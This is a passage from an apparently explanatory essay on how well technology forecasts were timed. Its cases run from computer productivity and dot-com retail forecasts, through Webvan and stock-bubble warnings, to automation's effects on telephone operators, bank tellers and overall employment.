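| 2 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 onwards | $11.5 million | $115,000 | $115,000 |

The official figures would show a 10 per cent fall in the first year and a 28 per cent rise in the third, although the true changes were zero and 15 per cent. The firm gives up $2 million in total and then gains $1.5 million a year, so it recovers its investment within a year and a half.

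Firms don't all start at once, which hides the gain further. If a fifth of firms are in the middle of a redesign, a fifth have finished and the rest haven't begun, average measured output per worker is $101,000. That is 1 per cent above the starting point, even though a fifth of firms already produce 15 per cent more than they used to.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the uncounted investment from share prices, reasoning that investors will pay more for a firm that has built something useful, whether or not statisticians count it. After allowing for investment tied to computers and software, they put total factor productivity at the end of 2017 about 16 per cent above the official level. But a firm's shares can also be expensive because it faces little competition, so the method may count market power as good organisation. The J-curve also lets an optimist explain any disappointing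 year as a year of hidden investment, so it needs support from evidence that doesn't depend on share prices.

*Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) found that workplaces in Britain owned by American multinationals got more output from their computers than those owned by other multinationals. The same was true of British workplaces after American firms took them over. The machines and the country were the same, so the difference was most likely management.

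### David's dynamo as a forecast

In his 1990 article, Paul David argued that the Solow paradox was no reason to give up on computers. He thought computers were still at an early stage, as electric motors had been before firms rebuilt their factories around them.

He later supported the comparison with figures. Computers supplied 0.56 per cent of the services that American firms got from their durable equipment in 1979 and 13.8 per cent in 1990, so their spread by the late 1980s roughly matched that of factory electrification at the start of the twentieth century. The two technologies were also spreading at nearly the same rate, about 26 per cent a year.

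David objected when people read this as a prediction that a surge would follow. In January 2000 he wrote that it was legitimate to use the dynamo to show that disappointment was premature, but that predicting that a surge must come, or when, was a different matter. He thought matching growth rates were probably a coincidence and that the path would depend on private and public decisions that nobody had yet made. Still, he called himself a cautious optimist and thought the slow growth of the previous two decades was unlikely to persist.

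The surge had in fact begun. US output per hour grew 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, about double the rate of the preceding two decades (Syverson 2017, *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*). Sceptics had mistimed it too. In May 1997, about two years after growth picked up, the economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt published *Waiting for Godot*, which warned of a long and uncomfortable transition.

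There is fairly good evidence that computers caused much of the late-1990s surge in productivity growth. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration between the first and second halves of the decade to information technology. Stiroh (2002) found that productivity growth sped up more in the industries that had invested most heavily in it. However, Oliner and Sichel's two-thirds includes the rapid productivity gains of computer and chip makers, which didn't depend on reorganising offices and so don't support David's mechanism.

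David gave no date, so the timing can only be judged by applying his comparison more literally than he wanted. If the late 1980s corresponded to about 1900, a productivity surge like that of the 1920s should have come in about 2007. It came twelve years earlier, and anyone who had planned by the dynamo's timetable would still have been waiting for it after it was over. David had also shown mathematically that a cost-saving technology has its largest effect on productivity growth after it passes the halfway mark in adoption, as electric motors did around 1919. The share for computers was still under 38 per cent in 1997, so the surge came early by this test too.

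From 2005 to 2015 output per hour grew by only 1.3 per cent a year, according to Syverson, and growth slowed in most other rich countries too. David's comparison is weakest here, because the faster growth in American factories after 1919 lasted more than three decades, while the gains from computers lasted about nine years and never reached the 3.4 per cent a year of the post-war period.

Some of the reorganisation David had hoped for came long after the surge. He expected firms to save a lot on office space as more people worked from home over data links, and noted that in the meantime they were paying for both the links and the offices. Most firms kept paying for both until the 2020 pandemic.

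If reorganising an office raises its output only once, the surge in growth should be short. Suppose every firm gains 15 per cent, as in the example above, and the gains are spread evenly over ten years. Annual growth is about 1.4 percentage points higher for those ten years, which is close to the difference between Syverson's two periods, and then returns to its earlier rate. A forecaster who was right that computers would raise the level of productivity could still be badly wrong about its growth in the decade after the surge.

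## Online shopping and the dot-com boom

During the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, which ended in March 2000, investors bought shares in almost any company that planned to sell something over the internet. Optimists forecast that Americans would soon do a sizeable part of their shopping online, and sceptics forecast that share prices would fall a long way. Both things happened, but many people on each side lost money because they had the dates wrong.

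### Forecast sales and actual sales

Two market research firms, Forrester Research and Jupiter Communications, published the best-known forecasts of US online retail sales. The Census Bureau began measuring those sales at the end of 1999. The table compares seven forecasts with annual totals, summed from the quarterly figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026).

| Forecaster and date | Target year | Forecast | Census figure for that year | First year sales reached the forecast |
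|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter, November 1998 | 2002 | $41bn | $43.5bn | 2002 |
| Forrester, 1998 | 2003 | $108bn | $55.7bn | 2006 |
| Jupiter, September 1999 | 2003 | $78bn | $55.7bn | 2005 |
| Forrester, 1999 | 2004 | $184bn | $70.3bn | 2011 |
| Jupiter, August 2000 | 2003 | $86.3bn | $55.7bn | 2005 |
| Forrester, August 2000 | 2003 | $143.8bn | $55.7bn | 2010 |
| Forrester, later in 2000 | 2005 | $269bn | $88.8bn | 2014 |

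Jupiter's first forecast, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Internet sales to reach new heights*, was almost exactly right. The other six forecasts were too high, and Forrester's grew less accurate as the boom went on. Forrester's *The Web And Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales* forecast three times the Census figure.

The mechanism behind these forecasts was sound. In InternetNews' *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003*, Forrester analyst James McQuivey described a cycle in which more shoppers attract more retailers, whose competition attracts more shoppers. Forrester expected worries about security and privacy to fade as people discovered how convenient online shopping was, and over time those worries did.

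How late Forrester's 1998 forecast was depends on what counts as retail. Its $108 billion for 2003 included nearly $30 billion of travel, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) leaves out online travel services and ticket agencies. Without travel, the forecast was about $78 billion, which sales in the Census series passed in 2005. Forrester later put 2003 sales at $95.7 billion with travel, as the baseline for a new forecast. By that count, the 1998 forecast was 13 per cent too high.

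Forrester also said in 1998 that online sales would make up 6 per cent of consumer retail spending by 2003. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), the share was under 2 per cent in 2003 and did not pass 6 per cent until the end of 2013. But if its forecast of $108 billion was 6 per cent, Forrester was assuming total retail spending of $1.8 trillion, while the Census figures imply about $3.2 trillion. $108 billion is 3.4 per cent of the larger total, a share that online sales reached in 2007.

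A reader could therefore call this forecast roughly on time, or late by two, four or ten years. Forecasters avoid such arguments by setting in advance a resolution criterion, an observable test of whether the forecast came true. Here, the criterion would have been a named statistic with a stated definition of retail.

The forecasts made in 2000 overestimated growth under any definition of online sales. Richtmyer (2000), in *Online sales on the rise*, reported that Forrester expected sales to rise from $38.8 billion that year to $143.8 billion in 2003, or 55 per cent a year. Jupiter's figures imply growth of 46 per cent a year, but actual growth was 27 per cent, according to the Census figures.

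Both firms had recently made the opposite mistake and forecast too low. In 1997 Forrester forecast $7.2 billion for 2000 and Jupiter $15.6 billion, but the Census total was $27.2 billion. Forrester's Christopher Kelley attributed the unexpected growth to cheap computers and free internet access, and expected it to continue. Jupiter's Vipul Patel thought heavy marketing by internet companies had caused "an almost artificial jump" in online shopping, and that the spending might not continue. Investors were paying for much of that marketing, so the boom itself caused part of the growth from 1997 to 2000.

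InternetNews' *Holiday Sales Could Lift Online Spending* (1999) reported Jupiter's $78 billion forecast but also warned that the share of satisfied online shoppers had dropped from 88 per cent in the second quarter of 1998 to 74 per cent in the fourth.

Forrester's *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* mainly overestimated how much each household would spend online. It forecast that 49 million households would spend $3,738 each. The number of households was not far off, since Forrester's later figures imply about 38 million in 2003, with nearly 5 million more joining each year. But those 38 million spent only about $2,500 each. Forrester had expected spending per household to more than triple in five years as people began to buy everyday goods such as groceries online.

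Forecasts fell after the crash and eventually became too low. ClickZ's *E-Commerce Trudges Through Current Slowdown* reported that Jupiter had cut its forecast for 2005 from $118 billion to $104 billion, which was still 17 per cent too high. In January 2004, according to MediaPost's *Study Finds Online Retail To Reach $65 Billion in '04* (2004), Jupiter expected $117 billion in 2008. The Census figure for 2008 was $138 billion, despite that year's recession.

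In the third quarter of 2026, online sales were 17.2 per cent of US retail sales before seasonal adjustment, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) puts the share at nearly 18 per cent, probably because it uses the adjusted figures. The share jumped from 11.9 to 16.3 per cent in one quarter of 2020, when the pandemic closed shops, then fell and did not return to that level until 2025. In 2018 and 2019 it rose by about one percentage point a year. At that pace it would have reached about 17.5 per cent by the end of 2025, slightly more than the actual 16.7 per cent, so the pandemic seems to have brought online sales forward without adding much in the long run.

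### Webvan

Forrester said in 1998 that groceries would be slow to sell online because nobody had a feasible way to distribute them. Louis Borders, co-founder of the Borders bookshop chain, started Webvan to provide one. The company built a highly automated warehouse in Oakland, California, and delivered from it in its own trucks. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Webvan Could Have Learned from Tesco*, Webvan charged up to 5 per cent less than supermarkets and delivered free on orders of $50 or more. In July 1999, soon after its website opened, it hired the engineering firm Bechtel to build 26 more warehouses like the one in Oakland for $1 billion.

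SupplyChainBrain's *Webvan* reports that the company planned for each warehouse to fill 8,000 orders a day averaging $103, or about $300 million a year per warehouse and $7.8 billion for all 26. That was little more than 1 per cent of the roughly $655 billion Americans spent on groceries each year, but Webvan could only sell to people willing to buy groceries online. Buyouts' *Webvan Financing Brings Web Grocers Home* reported that Jupiter expected all online grocers to sell $3.5 billion by 2002, less than half of what Webvan planned to sell. InternetNews' *Online Grocery Sales $10.8 Billion in 2003* reported a higher forecast from Forrester, which still called online groceries "a tiny market". Forrester later counted $3.7 billion of online food and drink sales in 2003, so Jupiter's forecast was about right.

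Investors valued Webvan at $7.9 billion on the day it went public in November 1999, according to The Seattle Times' *HomeGrocer Webvan a timeline* (2001). Kroger, the largest supermarket operator in the country, was worth $18.3 billion.

Webvan had long predicted that a warehouse would cover its running costs after five quarters. When its Oakland warehouse reached that point, the company gave its results in a conference call, which Supermarket News reported.

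| Oakland warehouse | Planned at full capacity | Needed to break even | Actual after five quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders a day | 8,000 | 3,300 to 3,500 | 2,350 |
| Average order | $103 | $110 | $105 |
| Sales a day | $824,000 | $363,000 to $385,000 | $247,000 |

Webvan's Oakland warehouse was selling about two-thirds of what it needed to and less than a third of what it was designed to handle. More time might have closed the first gap, but the second was much harder to close because customers didn't order often. Knowledge at Wharton reported that the average customer used Webvan less than twice in three months, and that about half of those who tried it never came back. At two orders a quarter, filling one warehouse would take about 365,000 customers, and filling 26 would take about 9.5 million. Forrester expected only about 17 million American households to buy anything online in 1999.

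Delivery was expensive for the same reason. If a driver earns $30 an hour, each delivery costs $5 in wages at six deliveries an hour, but $15 if customers are scattered and the driver makes only two. In The Seattle Times' *Webvan* (2001), the finance professor Paul Malatesta said that grocery delivery had worked in dense neighbourhoods, where a low-paid worker mostly packed boxes and rode elevators, but would not be profitable with $100,000 trucks in the suburbs. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare estimate that, even at full capacity, delivery would have cost a Webvan warehouse about $29 million a year more than supplying supermarkets. That is nearly 10 per cent of sales, in a business with very thin margins. The savings from having no shops had to cover this extra cost as well as the lower prices.

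By the end of 2000 Webvan had lost $612.7 million since its founding, according to E-Commerce Times. It closed in July 2001 and filed for bankruptcy. GlobeSt's *Webvan Group Drives Off Into Sunset* (2001) says the company had raised about $800 million and had about 750,000 active customers in seven areas, an average of roughly 107,000 per area.

The online grocery services that succeeded later mostly avoided building warehouses before they had customers. Tesco, the British supermarket chain, had staff pick online orders from the shelves of its existing shops, so it could start in a new town with a few vans. Instacart, founded in 2012, sent shoppers in their own cars to other companies' supermarkets and directed them by smartphone. Webvan's drivers and customers didn't have smartphones. Forrester's 1999 release had predicted that well-known merchants with strong offline operations would win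 in online retail. That was wrong for general goods, where Amazon came out ahead, but fairly accurate for groceries.

Automated warehouses could work too. Ocado, an online grocer founded in 2000, built them gradually in Britain, which is smaller and more densely populated than the United States. It reported its first annual pre-tax profit for 2014. Webvan's backers would have needed to be similarly patient, but Webvan signed its contract with Bechtel on the assumption that they wouldn't have to be.

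### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

The 1998 article in *The Christian Science Monitor* that reported Jupiter's forecast also stated that digital traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce had published the same claim that April in its report *The Emerging Digital Economy*. Executives at WorldCom, a telecoms company that owned one of the largest internet networks, often repeated it.

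Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratories, and his colleague Kerry Coffman checked the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), they used the figures they could collect from network operators and found that traffic was doubling about once a year. It had doubled every three or four months only briefly, in 1995 and 1996, but people kept repeating the claim after growth slowed. Forrester made a similar error in 2000 when it projected the previous three years' growth forward.

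Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.6-fold in a year. Over four years it doubles 14.6 times and grows about 25,000-fold, while traffic that doubles once a year grows 16-fold. A company that built a network in 1998 for the traffic it expected in 2002 would have had to wait until 2012 to fill it, even if traffic had kept doubling every year.

Forrester built its retail forecasts from households and spending, so the traffic claim did not affect them directly. But telecoms companies used the claim to justify laying optical fibre, and several built competing networks along the same routes. In September 2002 The Wall Street Journal reported that companies were using less than 3 per cent of the fibre in the ground. Some of the unused fibre was a sensible precaution, since digging the trench is the main cost and spare strands are cheap. New equipment had also multiplied the amount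 of data each strand could carry, which an accurate traffic forecast would not have shown.

Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5 per cent of it for $250 million. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy that July, though its managers had also falsified its accounts. People did eventually send huge amounts of data over the internet, but the investors who profited from the cables were mostly those who bought them cheaply after the crash.

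### Forecasts that share prices would fall

On 3 December 1996 the economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller told the Federal Reserve Board that American shares were overpriced. Two days later the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high.

In *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook* (1998), Campbell and Shiller compared share prices with companies' average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years, because a single year's profits can be unusually good or bad. The ratio had averaged about 16 since the late nineteenth century, but it was about 28 in January 1997. Prices had usually stagnated or fallen after earlier peaks in the ratio, so they forecast that real share prices would fall substantially over the next ten years and that investors would earn almost nothing after inflation.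 They had less evidence than 125 years of data might suggest, because those years contain only twelve separate ten-year periods.

The table shows what happened to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

| Date | S&P 500 | Adjusted for inflation (December 1996 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 748 | 100 |
| March 2000 | 1,527 | 189 |
| October 2002 | 777 | 91 |
| December 2006 | 1,418 | 149 |
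| March 2009 | 677 | 67 |

Stock prices doubled before they fell. By October 2002 they were 9 per cent lower in real terms than when Campbell and Shiller spoke, so the warning about overvaluation looks right. But their forecast covered ten years, and at the end of that period real prices were about 50 per cent higher than when they spoke. The low of March 2009 is weak evidence for the forecast, because prices had by then gone through another boom and a banking crisis that the 1998 paper did not mention.

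Shiller made much the same argument in his book *Irrational Exuberance*, published in March 2000, the month the market peaked. The book made him famous for good timing, although the argument was more than three years old.

### Why a crash is hard to date

If a share is worth $50 but trades at $100, traders should be able to profit by betting against it, and their bets should bring the price down. Economists call this arbitrage. The usual method is short selling, in which a trader borrows a share, sells it, and buys it back later to return it.

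Suppose a trader with $100 of savings borrows one share and sells it at $100. If the price falls to $50, the trader gains $50. If it rises to $200 first, the loss equals the trader's entire savings, and the lender will demand the share back or more security well before then. A later fall to $50 doesn't help, because the trader has already had to buy the share back. The S&P 500 doubled between December 1996 and March 2000, so a trader who sold it short on these terms in 1996 could have been right that it was overvalued and still lost nearly everything.

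Professional traders face a further problem, which Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). They mostly manage other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results. When a trader has bet against an overpriced share and its price rises further, betting against it becomes more attractive, but the clients see a loss and withdraw their money. The trader then has to buy shares back, which pushes the price up even more.

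Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier gave another reason in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003). No single trader is big enough to bring the market down, so a trader who knows that prices are too high still has to guess when enough others will sell. Until then it pays to hold on. Suppose prices rise by 5 per cent in each month without a crash and fall by 40 per cent in a crash, and the chance of a crash in any month is 10 per cent. The average monthly gain from staying in is

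0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 40 = 0.5 per cent

so a trader who doesn't mind the risk will stay, and the chance that the boom lasts at least another year is 0.9 multiplied by itself twelve times, or 28 per cent. Everyone in this example could agree that prices are too high without being able to say when they will fall. If they did agree on a date, they would all try to sell the day before, and the crash would come earlier.

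Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found some support for this in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004). Although hedge funds are free to bet against shares, they held a larger proportion of their portfolios in technology shares than the market as a whole did, and they often sold individual shares before their prices collapsed.

### What being early cost

Julian Robertson's hedge fund firm, Tiger Management, refused to buy technology shares that it thought overpriced. The money it managed fell from about $22 billion in August 1998 to about $6 billion on 30 March 2000, when Robertson announced that it would close. The Nasdaq, the exchange where most technology companies traded, had peaked less than three weeks earlier. Some of Tiger's losses came from other trades, including a bet against the Japanese yen, and clients had also withdrawn billions. In London, Tony Dye, the chief investment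 officer of the fund manager Phillips & Drew, had kept a large part of clients' money in cash because he thought shares were too expensive. He left the firm in March 2000.

The Nasdaq index then fell by 78 per cent and took until 2015 to regain its peak. Webvan's shareholders lost everything. Someone who bought Amazon shares at their high in December 1999 was right about online shopping and about which company would dominate it. That investor had still lost 94 per cent by the autumn of 2001 and did not break even until October 2009.

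An ordinary saver could sell stocks too early and still come out ahead. Someone who sold an S&P 500 fund in December 1996, bought short-term government debt and waited until October 2002 would have earned about twice as much as someone who kept the fund. But that saver would have had to watch other people's shares double over more than three years, which Robertson's clients had not been willing to do.

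## Warnings that automation would end work

People have long warned that machines would leave most workers with nothing to do. These warnings usually combine the claim that machines will take over particular tasks, such as connecting a telephone call or counting out cash, with the claim that lasting mass unemployment will follow. The two claims need separate tests, because most jobs contain several tasks, and a person who loses one job may find another.

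### Four forecasts, 1930 to 1966

The British economist Keynes (1930) made the term "technological unemployment" famous in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He meant unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He thought that within his own lifetime farms, mines and factories might need only a quarter of the effort they then used. He predicted that by about 2030 living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high as in 1930, and that people might share the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week.

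Keynes first gave the essay as a talk in 1928, before the Depression put millions out of work. In *Labour's Paradise Lost* (2012), his biographer Skidelsky notes that Keynes distinguished technological unemployment from unemployment caused by slumps.

In a 1957 lecture quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and Allen Newell announced that machines that could think, learn and create already existed. They expected enormous changes within about ten years, including a computer as world chess champion. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, forty years after the lecture.

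In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Among websites that collect old forecasts, *This week in The History of AI* traces this sentence to the 1960 book, and AGIRecord traces it to *The Shape of Automation* (1965), in which Simon reprinted it. The predicted date was therefore 1980 or 1985, and the forecast was wrong in either case. Open Philanthropy (2016), in a review of early AI forecasts, attributes some of the optimism to a belief that researchers would soon work out how people think. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man*, told readers of Fortune that a "colossal job" remained.

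Simon did not expect mass unemployment. He distinguished what machines would be able to do from what they could do profitably. He thought people would keep the work in which they had a comparative advantage, meaning the work where machines beat them by the least. He expected this to include work in rough, irregular surroundings and face-to-face service. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems.

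The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution expected mass unemployment. In March 1964 it sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum whose signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. They believed that the combination of computers and self-regulating machines, which they called "cybernation", would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. They thought it was already creating a permanent class of poor and jobless people.

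"The Triple Revolution" (1964) noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1960, yet unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent. It estimated that 8 million people wanted work, twice the official figure, which left out those who had stopped looking. It credited private industry's own efforts with only 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. It predicted that private firms would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years if machines spread to services as well. It called on the government to guarantee everyone an income, whether or not they worked.

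The memorandum set no deadline, but its signers said that these problems were not three or four generations away. The White House replied that the president had already asked Congress for a commission. That August, Congress approved the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included Robert Solow, who later wrote the line about computers and productivity statistics, and Walter Reuther, leader of the car workers' union. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission's report, concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

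| Forecast | What machines would do | Lasting mass unemployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes, 1930 | Cut the effort in farming, mining and manufacturing to a quarter within his lifetime | No, a temporary phase followed by a fifteen-hour week |
| Simon, 1960 | Be capable of any human work by 1980 | No |
| Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964 | Produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour | Yes, and already beginning |
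| National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, 1966 | Advance quickly, but without a sharp break in the next ten years | No, provided that spending kept up |

Simon, who made the most extreme forecast about tasks, thought it had no such consequence for employment.

### Telephone operators

Early telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a switch that did this automatically in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was diverting his calls to her husband, a competitor. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives to find out why AT&T then took almost ninety years to replace its operators.

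AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor gave better service. It installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. At a congressional hearing in 1940, a speaker warned that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years". AT&T converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, on 4 June 1978.

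AT&T had a strong reason to automate quickly. A network with *N* subscribers has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 1,000 subscribers have about 500,000 possible connections and 45,000 have just over a billion. In a large city a call often passed through several operators, and the number of operators grew faster than the number of subscribers. By 1930 an AT&T manager feared that the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities as operators. AT&T also had plenty of money and made its own equipment.

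But AT&T had built its business around operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped people who didn't know a number. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, which they could not do on a dial that had only numbers, so AT&T printed letters beside the numbers to let them dial the start of the name. It also had to issue new telephones and directories, rewire exchanges, connect automatic exchanges to manual ones, teach the public to dial and persuade regulators to approve new prices. These were complementary investments, like the new factory layouts that electric motors required.

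Even after AT&T had worked out how to automate its telephone exchanges, automatic switches were worth their cost only where there were enough subscribers. They saved a lot of money in big cities but little in small towns, where one operator could connect everyone. The company therefore converted small exchanges only as the equipment improved and the towns grew. The Depression and wartime copper shortages also delayed conversion, but too briefly to explain much of the lag.

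The number of telephone operators at first kept rising as dial service spread, according to the census counts in *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024).

| Year | Share of AT&T telephones with dial service | Operators in the telephone industry | Operators at other firms' switchboards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost none | 134,600 | 5,700 |
| 1930 | 32% | 182,000 | 22,800 |
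| 1940 | 60% | 152,700 | 41,200 |

The number of telephone operators in the United States rose by 46 per cent in the 1920s, because Americans were making many more calls and businesses were installing their own switchboards. A forecaster who looked only at the national total in 1930 might have concluded that the automatic switch had put nobody out of work.

Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 small and medium-sized cities that switched to dial by 1940 with about 2,600 that did not. After a switch, the number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent, which removed nearly 2 per cent of all the jobs young women held there. Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogists' family trees to follow individual operators from one census to the next, since most women changed their names when they married.

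Women who were telephone operators before their city switched to dial service were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later. Among those over 25, the chance of having any job fell by about 7 points. Those who worked were more often in lower-paid occupations. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators in the early 1930s, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had jobs elsewhere, many after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay.

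Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have jobs as those in other cities. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in local industries that had not employed any before, and more worked in restaurants. Their wages did not clearly fall, although the data were too rough to rule out a 10 per cent change. Employment fell after a switch only in the cities where the Depression was most severe.

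The forecasts were right that machines would take over telephone operators' tasks and that operators would lose their jobs, but the next generation did not face lasting unemployment. This is good evidence about one occupation and weaker evidence about a technology that affects most occupations at once, because young women who would have become operators could still become typists.

### Bank tellers

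For most of the twentieth century, much of a bank teller's work was counting cash. American banks began to install cash machines around 1970 and had about 400,000 by 2010, yet the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to roughly 600,000 in the late 2000s. Anyone who assumed that automating a task would eliminate the job would have expected tellers to disappear. Forecasters later made the same assumption about radiologists.

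According to the economist James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015), the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. The remaining tellers spent less time on cash and more on selling the bank's other services.

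By Bessen's figures, each branch needed 13 tellers instead of 20, while the number of branches rose by 43 per cent. Keeping total teller jobs constant would have taken a rise of 54 per cent, so those branches had 7 per cent fewer tellers overall. The new branches made up for most of the loss, and the national growth in teller jobs must have come from elsewhere or from other years. Banks opened more branches partly because branches had become cheaper, and partly because the government relaxed the rules against operating across state lines in 1994.

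The number of tellers did eventually fall. Customers began to deposit cheques and pay bills on their phones, so they visited branches less, and banks closed many branches. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 350,000 tellers in 2023, roughly 40 per cent below the peak, and expected a further fall of 15 per cent by 2033. It would be generous to call a 1970 forecast that cash machines would eliminate tellers merely early, because the cash machine took over a task inside the branch, and the later decline came from customers having less reason to go there.

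The fall in teller numbers did not produce lasting unemployment. Between 2010 and 2023, more than 200,000 US teller jobs disappeared, while the national unemployment rate fell from 9.6 to 3.6 per cent. Tellers were too small a part of the workforce to affect that rate much, so the claim that automation causes mass unemployment needs to be tested on the whole economy.

### Unemployment after the memorandum

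The commission used a simple rule to explain the unemployment of the late 1950s. To keep the unemployment rate steady, output has to grow at a particular rate:

growth in output = growth in the labour force + growth in output per hour − fall in hours per worker

For the decade after 1965, the commission expected the labour force to grow by 1.9 per cent a year, output per hour to grow by 2.8 per cent and hours per worker to fall by about 0.3 per cent. Output would therefore have to grow by about 4.4 per cent a year to keep unemployment from rising, even if machines improved at their usual pace.

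From 1953 to 1960, output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year, and unemployment rose. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented the rise, and blamed the government for not doing enough to support spending. After 1960, output grew by more than 4.5 per cent a year, helped by a large tax cut in 1964. Unemployment fell from 5.6 per cent to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965.

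The committee and the commission also disagreed about who would be left behind. The committee argued that machines were gaining skills faster than many people could. If so, the least educated should have gained little from the recovery, but they gained the most. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent among college graduates. The commission compared the labour market to a queue, in which employers reach the people at the back when they need enough workers.

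The committee's other predictions also failed. Unemployment was 3.5 per cent in 1969, and private employers, who employed about 48.6 million people in 1964, employed more than 130 million by the mid-2020s. Growth in output per hour, which the committee had expected to speed up, slowed sharply after 1973. It should have sped up if machines had been replacing workers on the scale the signers described.

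The commission was also wrong, because it was too optimistic. It asked government statisticians to project 1975 employment assuming an unemployment rate of 3 per cent, and the actual rate that year was 8.5 per cent. Its members had written that any future rise in unemployment would be the fault of public policy, not technology. The recession that followed the 1973 oil shock fits that description fairly well. But the claim that policy is always at fault is as hard to refute as a warning with no deadline.

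Keynes forecast living standards well. Output per head in Britain and the United States is now more than four times its 1930 level. His forecast about effort was also reasonable for farming. The commission found that output per hour on American farms rose by 5.7 per cent a year from 1947 to 1964. At that rate, the effort needed per unit of output falls to a quarter in 25 years. The number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million over the same period. Many moved to cities and found other work, though the commission noted that too many had exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto.

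Keynes was wrong about the fifteen-hour week. The economist Kaushik Basu called the prediction far off the mark in *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, published by Project Syndicate. It looked better in the 1960s. According to the commission's figures, the average American worked 2,490 hours in 1929 and 1,999 in 1964, a fall of 14 hours a year. At that pace, the average would have reached 780 hours a year, or fifteen a week, in about 2051. But the decline then slowed, and Americans still work about 1,800 hours a year. People took most of the later gains as higher incomes, and Keynes had underestimated how much more they would want to buy.

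The Bureau of Labor Statistics put US unemployment at 4.0 per cent in January 2025, the same rate the commission gave in February 1966.

### Whether mass unemployment is only late

Some people still argue that the 1964 memorandum was right but early. A writer at Work's New Age (2014) wrote that the worst effects were taking longer than the signers had expected, and saw no good reason to think full employment would return this century. Unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent within five years. This is a weak form of the timing defence because it keeps the signers' mechanism and moves the date without explaining why the mechanism failed for fifty years.

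A better argument is that the unemployment rate hides the damage. It counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, as the signers pointed out in 1964. About 97 per cent of American men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work in the mid-1960s, compared with about 89 per cent in the mid-2020s. Automation probably caused some of this loss. But over the same period the share of all Americans of that age who had jobs rose from about two-thirds to about four-fifths, because many more women took paid work. That would have been very difficult if work had been scarce.

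The most serious argument for mass unemployment concerns machines that would leave people no tasks they could do better or more cheaply. Every machine so far has left some, so the argument does not depend on the historical record. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses kept their jobs in the railway age because railways needed wagons to carry goods to and from stations, and lost them once engines could do nearly everything a horse did.

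Economists usually answer these warnings in two ways. One is that employers invent new work. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that when automation makes labour plentiful, firms have a reason to find new uses for it. Feigenbaum and Gross think this best explains the new secretarial jobs in cities that had switched to dial telephones. The other answer is Simon's argument from comparative advantage, which works even if machines are better at everything.

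Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 letters or make 10 deliveries, and a person can write 5 letters or make 5 deliveries. The machine could write 10 letters in the time it takes to make one delivery, while the person could write only one. As long as machines are scarce, it makes sense to have them write letters and to hire people for deliveries.

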